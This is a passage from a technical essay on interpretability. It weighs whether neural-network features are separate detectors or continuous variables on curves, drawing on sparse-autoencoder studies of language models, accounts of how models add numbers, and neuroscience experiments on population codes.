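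One argument for this view is based on how researchers find features. They train a probe to detect a variable they have already chosen, and the probe may succeed even if the model never uses that variable. With a dictionary, researchers can find features before knowing what they represent, as they did in the character-counting study.

This is good evidence that the features reflect some structure in the activity, but not that the structure consists of separate detectors. Training a dictionary to use only a few directions at a time favours separate detectors from the outset and may divide a continuous curve into pieces. Researchers also add the labels later, by comparing the features with quantities they already understand.

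Another argument is that researchers can trace individual features through a computation. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and has features that stand in for part of the model's computation. For a given prompt, they graphed how features contributed to each other and to the output. Each feature in the graph has its own causes and effects, as Barlow's neurons did, whereas no single connection has to carry a variable.

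But the connections in the graph belong to the replacement model the researchers built, which reproduces the original imperfectly. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Being able to trace individual features is therefore useful in practice, but it supports the claim that features are the original model's own parts only to the extent that the replacement matches the original.

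### Two accounts of addition

Addition is a useful test because researchers have described it in both ways. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sum 36 + 59. To interpret the features, they plotted each feature's activity on additions of two numbers, each from 0 to 99. Some features responded to numbers in a broad range, such as those near 36, and others to every number with a particular last digit.

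The model combined these features along parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On another, a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these features favoured 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate within four of the true sum would have given the same answer.

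This gets a precise value from imprecise detectors. A local code would need 199 units to represent the possible sums, from 0 to 198, but ten last-digit detectors and 20 detectors for ranges of ten would be enough to distinguish them all. Unlike the edge detectors, the last-digit detectors have receptive fields with many gaps, since the detector for a last digit of 5 responds to 5, 15, 25 and so on.

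Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 plus 9 active in text that contains no written sum. In one case, the model was predicting the year of a journal article by adding its volume number to a starting year. Because the feature is reused, it looks like a working part of the model with a role beyond one prompt.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent numbers on a generalised helix. This curve moves forward along one direction while going around four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Each circle takes two dimensions and the forward movement takes one, so the helix has nine dimensions.

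On a circle, one can add numbers by adding their angles. Each step on the circle of period 10 is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles for 36 + 59 are:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total after removing full turns | Angle for 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

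A network does not have to calculate the angles themselves. It can find the position for a sum from the coordinates of the two numbers, using identities such as

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum and then read the answer from it. They intervened on the models' activity and found evidence that the helix plays a causal role, but they did not establish exactly how the layers combine the two helices.

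The findings of the two accounts do not contradict each other, because they concern different models. The accounts also describe similar representations of numbers. A feature for numbers ending in 6 picks out one position on the circle of period 10, and a feature for numbers near 36 picks out a stretch of the circle of period 100.

The two papers differ more on how the model computes the sum. Lindsey and colleagues describe something like a lookup table, with a feature for a particular pair of last digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe trigonometry. But a lookup table can implement the trigonometry. Suppose a layer has one detector for each of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits, and each detector writes its answer as a position on the circle of period 10. The detector for 6 and 9 writes 180°, the position for 5, which is also the result of adding the angles for 6 and 9.

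Such pair detectors might be the missing mechanism in GPT-J and the other models, or those models might multiply the waves without a detector for any particular pair. Applying both methods to one model would help to decide. The answer matters for the detector view because a detector for 6 and 9 does not respond to 7 and 8. Both pairs add up to 15 and give the same position for the sum, so describing only the sum leaves out which detector produced it.

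## The view that the continuous variable is the real feature

On this view, a network represents a quantity as a position on a curve or surface in activation space, and the analyst's method divides that curve or surface into separate detectors, much as centimetre marks divide a length.

Treating the continuous variable as the real feature fits poorly with the usual picture of a language model, in which each concept is represented as a single direction and an activity vector is the sum of a few such directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) questioned the single-direction claim in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, arguing that some features are inherently multi-dimensional. Their best-known examples are circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

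They needed a way to tell a genuine multi-dimensional feature from several simpler ones, so they defined a feature as reducible if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds that each have their own direction are an example of the second. A circle is not reducible in either way, because the two coordinates of a point on it constrain each other and both are nonzero almost everywhere.

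Real activity rarely fits such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close it comes. One of their measures is the largest fraction of points for which a single weighted sum of the coordinates is near zero. If each of seven breeds has its own direction, the strength along any one direction is zero for the other six breeds, or 86%. If seven days lie evenly around a circle, a straight line can pass through at most two of them, or 29%.

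They found the circles by grouping the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that pointed in similar directions. Two entries could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at once. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the autoencoder is likely to learn many entries in the same plane. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the group for days ranked 9th on the combined measures of irreducibility, the group for twentieth-century years ranked 15th, and the group for months ranked 28th.

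Two larger models also used their circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues moved the activity to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a circle in a model's activity does not show that the model can calculate with it.

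### Why a quantity would lie on a bent curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. A feature that is only present or absent has one value, while years form a line and hues form a circle. The paper assumes that the model maps values to directions continuously and one to one, so a line of values gives a curve with two ends, a circle gives a closed loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points.

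They checked this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years fell along the curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

Modell and colleagues also explain how distance along the curve could reflect distance between values. Suppose the cosine similarity of two directions depends only on the distance *d* between their values, through some function *g*(*d*²) that equals 1 when *d* is zero. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart. For nearby values, *g*(*d*²) is roughly 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², so the vectors are about

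√(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*

apart. The factor in front of *d* is the same everywhere. Equal changes in the value therefore cover equal lengths of curve, however much the curve bends.

The bending is useful because the next layer of a network works largely with weighted sums. On a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily as the value *z* goes from 0 to 1, as with Saund's single unit. If the curve passes through the points (*z*, *z*²) instead, the extra dimension lets the next layer detect middle values by computing the weighted sum 4*z* − 4*z*², which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Modell and colleagues suggest that models bend their curves so that weighted sums can compute more functions of the value.

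On this account, an analyst can obtain detectors from a curve by choosing which weighted sums to take. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) does something similar with the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B. Its method finds functions of the year that a weighted sum of the model's activity can predict, and uses them to reconstruct the curve. Modell rotated the first five functions so that each was close to zero over as much of the range as possible. The rotated functions approximately separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, so an analyst who saw only these functions might describe them as decade detectors.

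The curves may also reflect the text that models learn from. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and this regularity is enough to produce such curves.

### Does the number of detectors mean anything?

If detectors merely divide up a curve, a larger dictionary can divide it more finely. Suppose a dictionary has to rebuild points on a circle using one direction at a time, and its directions are evenly spaced. The table gives the average squared error as a share of the vector's squared length:

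| Directions | Stretch covered by each | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.3% |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.3% |

Each increase in dictionary size reduces the error, so training favors dividing the circle further. An analyst would count 8, 16 or 32 detectors in the same network, depending on the size of the dictionary.

Finer division does not by itself show that the underlying feature is continuous. A larger dictionary might also split a feature for dogs into features for breeds, and the network may distinguish those breeds. The argument is stronger for a circle because a circle has no natural number of pieces. But a larger dictionary doesn't always produce a finer division. In the character-counting study, dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way.

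Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when a dictionary would keep dividing a curve. They treat training as a problem of sharing out *N* dictionary entries. Feature *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ and receives *n*ᵢ entries, which leave a loss of *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), made up of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The best allocation minimises

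*p*₁*L*₁(*n*₁) + *p*₂*L*₂(*n*₂) + …

A feature that is either present or absent needs only one entry, so the next entry goes to the next most common feature. If all features are like this, *N* entries capture *N* features. But if each new entry for a curve reduces the loss on that curve a little further, another entry for a common curve may reduce the total loss more than the first entry for a rare feature.

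To see how much this matters, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on each feature is proportional to *n*^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

*N*^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features when β was much smaller than α, because nearly all the other entries went to the manifold.

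Their experiments with small autoencoders showed that the outcome depends on the shape of the data. When the points lay on a circle, adding entries gave each one a shorter arc and slightly reduced the loss. On some hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 entries.

The division stopped when the points also varied in distance from the centre, from 0.5 to 2. The loss then levelled off at about two entries per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues think these entries probably point in both directions along each axis, since an entry's strength cannot be negative. Each of the four would then respond to half the circle, with a strength that follows a cosine. Together they would form a coarse code with very broad detectors, and a larger dictionary would not add to it.

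The second case may be more realistic. Engels and colleagues found that points on their circles varied in distance from the centre, which made the overall shape closer to a cone. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against their own concern.

They also looked for tightly packed directions in real dictionaries, but the results were inconclusive. In dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B, few entries had a nearly parallel neighbour, and in the closest pairs from one of these dictionaries, one member of each pair never became active. A dictionary for the vision model Inception-v1 had many more nearly parallel pairs, but these could be duplicates. The number of detectors can be an artefact of dictionary size, but nobody has shown that it usually is.

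### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, make the most detailed case for treating curves and surfaces as the basic units. They model an activity vector as a sum of points from several manifolds:

**x** = **f**₁(*m*₁) + **f**₂(*m*₂) + …

Here *m*ᵢ is a position on the manifold for concept *i*, **f**ᵢ places that manifold in activation space, and the sum includes only the few concepts that are present. A sentence about a warm Tuesday might combine a point on a temperature curve with a point on a weekday circle. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the usual sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the model because they can analyse it exactly, but do not claim that networks satisfy it.

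They distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold:

| | Entries used | What happens along the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the dimensions the manifold occupies | The same entries stay active while their strengths change |
| Shattering | Many | One entry hands over to the next, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many | Overlapping groups of partly redundant entries take turns |

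Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Capture uses a few entries that respond across the whole manifold, while shattering uses entries with narrow receptive fields.

The number of dimensions a manifold occupies, *k*, can be larger than the number of quantities it represents. One angle fixes a position on a circle, but the circle occupies two dimensions. A dictionary captures a manifold to precision ε if it has a fixed group of at most *k* entries such that

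‖**x** − Σ *z*ᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point **x** on the manifold. The sum runs over the group, **d**ᵢ is an entry's direction, and *z*ᵢ(**x**) is its strength at that point.

Their subspace theorem gives conditions under which capture follows from accurate reconstruction. Some group of *k* directions must span exactly the flat space that contains the manifold. In addition, no two directions in the dictionary may have a cosine similarity above μ, where

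μ < 1/(2*k* − 1).

If the dictionary then rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ, an idealised decoder captures the manifold with an error of the same order as λ. For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so any two directions must be more than about 70° apart. For a curve in six dimensions, the minimum angle is about 85°.

The theorem assumes that a suitable group of directions already exists, so it doesn't imply that training will produce capture. Its conditions also exclude tiling, since eight directions spaced evenly around a circle are only 45° apart. The proof replaces the autoencoder's trained encoder with a procedure that selects the best directions one at a time.

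Bhalla and colleagues therefore used artificial data to test what training does. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed the resulting 48 manifolds at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each training vector was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The autoencoders had 512 entries and could use between 3 and 25 of them at a time.

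Capture is measured by how much of a manifold's variation the best *k* entries for that manifold can rebuild. With very few active entries, the autoencoder shared entries among unrelated manifolds and split each manifold across them. With an intermediate number, compact groups of entries spanned individual manifolds. With many, several entries duplicated one another, an effect called dilution.

Capture was best with about four active entries. This is surprisingly low, because the shapes occupy about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them at once should take about ten entries. In a separate analysis of which entries were active together, the groups matched the true manifolds most clearly with about 8 to 16 active entries, which is closer to that estimate. The manifolds stayed the same throughout, so whether the dictionary captured, shattered or diluted them depended on a setting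 the analyst chose.

### Five kinds of autoencoder on one language model

The same study then examined layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. To study temperature, colours, ages, places, weekdays and years, Bhalla and colleagues varied one item in a fixed sentence, such as the number in "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside". They used existing or generated text for formality, sentence length and political bias. When they plotted the activity in a few dimensions, it formed curved shapes in which similar values lay close together.

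They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on this layer, which differ mainly in how they keep most entries inactive:

- The standard kind penalises the total strength of the entries.
- TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each vector.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of vectors, so some can use more entries than others.
- JumpReLU gives each entry a threshold that it must pass to become active.
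- Matryoshka trains several nested dictionaries of increasing size.

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and the main analysis included only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activity. On average, they did not capture the manifolds compactly. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as the group of entries grew well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Bhalla and colleagues classify this as dilution. Individual entries reconstructed local patches, which together approximated the whole shape.

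The tuning curves for years show that, in most of the autoencoders, some entries responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A similar combination of broad ranges and last digits appeared when Claude 3.5 Haiku did addition.

The last-digit entries are hard to reconcile with the idea that each detector covers one stretch of a curve, because their receptive fields are full of gaps. The gaps close if the years lie on a helix that turns once every ten years, since years with the same last digit then lie along one side of it. But the same entries could also mean that the model represents a digit and a decade separately, instead of a single year.

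Bhalla and colleagues also compared the autoencoders with one another. The directions of individual entries matched only weakly, which fits earlier evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. But the patterns of activity across the entries matched closely on points from a given manifold. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that different autoencoders preserve the geometry but not the features.

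This is the most direct evidence that the detectors depend on the method while the curve does not. Some of the agreement is unavoidable, however, because any autoencoder that reconstructs the activity accurately must preserve its geometry, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. The agreement shows that the curve is present in the activity, but the model could still compute with something else, such as separate signals for digits and decades.

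### Finding which detectors belong together

If a manifold is spread over many entries, an analyst has to work out which entries belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped entries that pointed in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because the few entries that capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular to each other, and entries that tile different parts of it may point in quite different directions.

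Their alternative uses co-activation, which is how often entries are active together. Entries that capture a manifold are active at the same time, while entries that shatter it take turns. To detect both patterns, Bhalla and colleagues recorded each entry as on (*s* = 1) or off (*s* = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally developed for magnets. It gives each pattern of on and off entries a probability proportional to

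exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of entries and the second over single entries. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often an entry is active in general. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures how two entries are related once the model has taken the others into account. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if each tends to exclude the other. A strong coupling of either sign is a reason to put two entries in the same group.

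Bhalla and colleagues tested five ways of grouping entries on a set of nine, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three concepts most clearly. Neither similarity of direction nor the correlation between the entries' strengths recovered the groups. The test was small, but it shows that similarity of direction can miss a group.

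When Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to a whole dictionary, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without being given those concepts as targets. It also found a group that nobody had specified in advance, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still consider the method a workaround, because many entries respond to more than one thing, which blurs the couplings.

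### Chosen curves and empty arcs

Most of the curves in this research come from quantities that researchers chose and then varied in a fixed sentence. These curves are less surprising than they may seem, because any smooth response to a gradually changing input traces a curve, whatever the network does with it. However, the circles in GPT-2 and the group for scientific imprecision came from searches that did not start with a chosen variable, though such searches have produced few clear examples. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable multi-dimensional features, and one possibility they mention is that few exist. The variable view may therefore be right about years or temperatures without being a general account of what models represent.

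It is also unclear whether the curves are continuous. In a footnote, Bhalla and colleagues say they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and "partly hope". They apply it to curved shapes on which the activity appears to lie, and adopt the strict mathematical definition only as a working assumption. Researchers always have a finite number of points, and a fitted curve fills the gaps between them whether or not the model uses those intermediate values.

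Engels and colleagues acknowledged that the seven days on the weekday circle sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday", which moved the activity for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday", which moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with clock times. Early and late hours shifted the activity in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

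They also tried sentences that left the day uncertain, such as one about a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday. The activity stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it to a point between them. It ended up 21–27% closer to the centre when the two days were equally likely. One of Ballard's value units would behave in much the same way if its confidence fell.

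Ordinary web text did not produce points in the gaps between weekdays either. Gupta and colleagues analysed 32,799 excerpts that ended in a weekday, and compared each one with versions that ended in the other six days. After they removed the shifts that the context caused in all seven days alike, the points formed seven distinct clusters. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

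This counts against the best-known example of a continuous feature, but weekdays are discrete. Modell and colleagues' definition implies that a feature with seven values should give seven separate points. Gupta and colleagues left continuous quantities such as colour for future work. The circular arrangement also captures the fact that Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, which a list of seven detectors leaves out.

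Bhalla and colleagues liken the tuning curves of dictionary entries to those of place cells and of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. But the neurons that tile a space in the brain are physical parts with their own connections, and they exist whether or not anyone records from them. The comparison therefore supports the levels view at least as well, since it describes real detectors that together carry a quantity.

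A defender of the variable view can reply that dictionary entries differ from one autoencoder to the next, while neurons do not change with the method of analysis. This variation is a good reason to doubt that the entries are parts of the model, but it also weakens their comparison with neurons. The reply does not apply to the model's own units, whose tuning curves do not depend on which dictionary an analyst trains.

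## Where the two descriptions predict different behaviour

Experiments can distinguish the property description from the variable description because the two cover different ranges of activity patterns. A complete property description predicts an output for any combination of detector activities. A variable description treats the output as depending only on the value *x*, so it makes predictions only for the patterns that some value of *x* produces, which are the points on the feature manifold. The two descriptions can therefore differ when activity leaves the manifold. They can also differ on the manifold, if the output jumps where a smooth rule about *x* predicts a gradual change.

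### Patterns with no value, or with several

Suppose a row of eight value units represents the numbers 1 to 8, and each unit also responds at half strength to the numbers next to its own. Here are four patterns, with the activity-weighted average as the readout:

| What is present | Activity of units 1 to 8 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| The number 4 | 0 0 .5 1 .5 0 0 0 | 4 |
| The numbers 2 and 6 | .5 1 .5 0 .5 1 .5 0 | 4 |
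| One unclear number, from 2 to 6 | 0 .4 .4 .4 .4 .4 0 0 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | undefined |

When 2 and 6 are present, the average is 4, which nobody presented, and the unit for 4 is off. A single variable can't distinguish the first three rows or represent the last one.

Broad tuning can make two items look like one. If the tuning curves are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10° and the responses to different items add up, two equally strong items produce two peaks only if they are more than 20° apart. Closer items produce one peak halfway between them, so even a readout that detects peaks would give a single, wrong value.

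Someone who favours the variable description can reply that the population represents a probability distribution over *x*, and not a value of *x*. Zemel, Dayan and Pouget explored this idea in 1998, in *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes*. Barber, Clark and Anderson (2018), in *Neural Representation of Probabilistic Information*, develop a version of it in which the distribution is a weighted sum of fixed curves, one for each neuron:

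ρ(*x*) = *a*₁φ₁(*x*) + *a*₂φ₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙφₙ(*x*).

Here *a*ᵢ is a neuron's firing rate and φᵢ is its curve. The rule resembles Eliasmith and Anderson's decoding rule, except that each neuron contributes a curve instead of a number. The sum can be negative, which a probability can't be, so it only approximates the distribution.

Barber and colleagues tested the scheme on a distribution with two peaks, for *x* between −1 and 1. The result depended on how many independent shapes the neurons' curves could combine to make. With eight shapes, the decoded distribution matched the original quite well, but with two it was a straight line.

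The straight line is informative, because its formula is

ρ(*x*) = 1/2 + (3/2)*mx*,

where *m* is the mean of the original distribution. Equal peaks at −0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of zero and give a flat line, and so does a distribution with no peaks at all. This population keeps only the mean, so a description with one variable leaves out nothing that the population retains. That is enough for some purposes. Barber and colleagues use straight-line responses in a model of the neurons that hold the eyes still, and recover the eye position as the average of the decoded distribution. With eight shapes, the population keeps seven independent numbers, and one variable can't replace them.

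Two-peaked patterns therefore count against the claim that a population always holds a single value. They do not show that the quantity is an analyst's invention, because the pattern still represents a distribution over *x*. Peaks at 2 and 6 could mean that both numbers are present, or that only one is present and it could be either. We can tell which only from how later units use the pattern.

Language models also represent uncertainty about quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely followed the distribution. Its activity moved along one curve when the researchers varied the mean and along another when they varied the spread.

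In one test, the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000. The mean of the model's predictions soon caught up, but the predictions also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A description with a variable only for the mean leaves out this change in spread, and adding a second variable would account for it. The weekday circle would also need a second variable, because uncertainty about the day moved the activity towards the centre. In both cases, the extra variable keeps the description accurate but makes it more complex.

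### Silencing part of a population

The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, helps to control saccades, the fast eye movements from one point to another. Each cell's location in the colliculus corresponds to a saccade of a certain direction and size, but the cell is active before a wide range of saccades. *Distributed spatial coding in the superior colliculus* (McIlwain, 2009) reviews evidence that such cells still help to produce accurate and precise movements. According to *Single cell signals* (Sparks and Gandhi, 2003), the activity of a single collicular cell is not correlated with the parameters of the movement, and coarse coding best describes how the two are related.

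Lee, Rohrer and Sparks (1988) studied how the brain reads this population in *Population coding of saccadic eye movements by neurons in the superior colliculus*. They used lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to temporarily silence a small part of the population in monkeys, and measured the monkeys' saccades to visual targets.

A simplified example shows why this is a good test. Suppose three cells are active before each saccade. The middle cell prefers the distance to the target and has an activity of 2, while its neighbours prefer distances 2° shorter and 2° longer and have an activity of 1. The brain might follow the most active cell. It might also take the weighted average of the preferred distances, or add up a fixed contribution from each cell (a quarter of its preferred distance for each unit of activity). In a healthy colliculus, all three methods give the right distance. Silencing the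 cell that prefers 10° separates them:

| Distance to target | Most active cell | Weighted average | Fixed contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 8° | 7.3° | 5.5° |
| 10° | 8° or 12° | 10° | 5° |
| 12° | 12° | 12.7° | 9.5° |

The monkeys' saccades matched the weighted-average prediction. When the target corresponded to the centre of the silenced region, the eyes still landed on it but moved more slowly. When the target lay to one side of that region, the saccade missed it in the direction away from the silenced cells.

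The accurate saccades count against the view that each cell stands for its preferred movement, since the monkeys could still make the movement after losing the cells that preferred it most. They suggest that the rest of the brain extracts one quantity from the whole group. But the errors for the other targets depend on which cells are missing, so they can't be predicted from the intended saccade alone. We need the property description to work out which value the damaged population now holds, and then the variable description to predict how the eyes will move.

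The results do not establish that the brain calculates an average, because another proposed mechanism could produce much the same outcome. In vector summation with saturation, which Katnani, Van Opstal and Gandhi (2012) discuss, the cells' contributions add up until the total reaches a limit. If some cells are silent, the others could contribute more before the total reaches that limit.

### Adding a second signal

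Experimenters can also disturb a population by introducing a value that is not in the stimulus. The middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex has neurons that respond to the direction of motion. Those with similar preferred directions lie close together, so a weak current from one electrode activates a group with roughly the same preferred direction.

Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992), in *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, electrically stimulated groups of neurons with similar preferred directions while monkeys judged the direction of noisy motion. The stimulation biased the monkeys' choices towards the group's preferred direction. But the monkeys could choose only that direction or its opposite, so averaging the real and artificial signals could have produced the same choices as following the stronger signal.

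Nichols and Newsome (2002), in *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction*, removed this restriction by letting monkeys report any direction. When the visual motion and the stimulated neurons' preferred direction were far apart but not nearly opposite, the two signals combined, and the reports fell between the two directions, as vector averaging predicts. When the directions were nearly opposite, the signals seemed to compete, and the reports fitted a winner-take-all rule, in which the stronger signal determines the answer.

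A vector sum can look like winner-take-all when two directions are nearly opposite, so MT may only appear to behave like a single variable in some states and like a set of rival detectors in others. Suppose the visual motion is at 0° and the artificial signal is half as strong. If the artificial signal is at 90°, the sum of the two arrows points to about 27°. If it is at 170°, most of the shorter arrow cancels against the longer one, and the sum points to about 10°. Winner-take-all would give 0°, so it would be hard to tell the two rules apart from a monkey's report.

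Equally strong signals give a clearer test. With signals at 0° and 170°, the vector sum points to 85°, while winner-take-all gives either 0° or 170°. But the sum is only about 17% as long as either signal's vector, so small fluctuations could turn it towards either signal. The averaging result is therefore firmer evidence about how the brain reads MT than the winner-take-all result. It rules out a pure winner-take-all readout, whereas the competition between opposite directions does not clearly require a rule other than the vector sum.

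### Outputs that jump

A lookup table stores a separate output for each detector. Suppose four detectors prefer the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the table gives the outputs 10, 20, 30 and 40. A network that multiplies a variable by 10 gives the same answers for these four inputs, so one has to test the inputs in between:

| Input | Table, most active detector only | Table, neighbouring entries blended | Multiplication by 10 |
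|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.2 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| 2.4 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| 2.6 | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| 2.8 | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| 3.0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The jump from 20 to 30 in the second column shows that those outputs come from a table. The blended table gives the same outputs as multiplication, so smooth behaviour does not rule out separate entries.

The two descriptions predict different outputs when an experimenter changes one table entry. If the entry for 3 changes from 30 to 90, the blended table gives 62 for an input of 2.6 and 90 for an input of 3, but its outputs for 1 and 2 stay the same. The multiplying network has no entry for 3, so to get 90 from an input of 3 it must multiply by 30, which also changes the output for 1 from 10 to 30.

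The same test would help distinguish the two accounts of addition. If a model uses a separate detector for the last digits 6 and 9, disabling that detector should disrupt 36 + 59 but not 37 + 58, although both sums are 95. Damaging a shared representation of the sum should disrupt both calculations.

Whether a table produces visible jumps depends partly on how broadly its detectors respond. Suppose the detectors have Gaussian tuning curves of width *s* and the output is the average of the stored entries, weighted by activity. Between the inputs 2 and 3, counting only the two nearest detectors, the share of the weight that goes to the detector for 3 is

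1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* − 2.5)/*s*²)).

This share rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of about 4.4*s*². When *s* is 0.2, that distance is only 0.18, so the output looks like a staircase. When *s* is 0.5, it is 1.1, which is more than the distance between the detectors, and the steps disappear. The same four detectors and four entries can therefore behave like a list or like a quantity, depending on *s*. The smooth version works because neighbouring entries are similar, which is the averaging condition that Hinton and colleagues set for coarse coding. If the entries were 10, 90, 20 and 70, blending would still give a continuous output, but the output would not follow a simple rule in *x*.

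A system that tracks a continuous variable can also produce jumps, so jumps alone do not prove that a network uses a table. A thermostat measures a continuous temperature and switches the heating on at a threshold, and a language model that tracks a continuous quantity must still choose between separate words. The two descriptions differ in where they predict the jumps. A table jumps halfway between its detectors' preferred values whatever the task, while a threshold on a variable moves when the task changes. In the line-breaking task, for instance, the threshold on the character count moves with the line width.

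### Changing one feature or moving along the curve

Researchers often change a language model's activity while it runs to change its output, which is called steering. Raising the strength of a dictionary feature should be a sensible way to steer if the feature is a separate part of the model. But if the feature covers only one stretch of a curve, raising it alone should push the activity off the curve.

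Suppose dictionary features tile a circle, as in the toy experiments of Michaud and colleagues, and the circle has a radius of 1 and eight evenly spaced feature directions. The activity starts at 0°, where the 0° feature has a strength of 1 and the others are off. Moving it along the circle to 45° means lowering the 0° feature to 0 while raising the 45° feature to 1. If the 0° feature stays at 1, raising the 45° feature to 1 moves the activity only to 22.5° and increases its distance from the centre to 1.85. Reaching 40° this way means raising the 45° feature to 7.4, which puts the activity 8.1 from the centre, far from anything the network normally produces.

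*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes steering Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing one feature at a chosen strength. The researchers typically had to use strengths outside the observed range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because they changed only one feature, while related features that would normally be active with it stayed the same. Extreme strengths, like 100 times the observed maximum, usually made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

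Bhalla and colleagues likewise suggest that steering with single features is often weak or brittle because it moves the activity off a curved shape instead of along it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) improved steering by including features with similar representations, which fits this explanation, but related features might work better together for other reasons. Single features also do not always perform badly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that steering with sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

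The most detailed measurements of steering along a curve come from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activity over questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages and did the same for the model's output probabilities.

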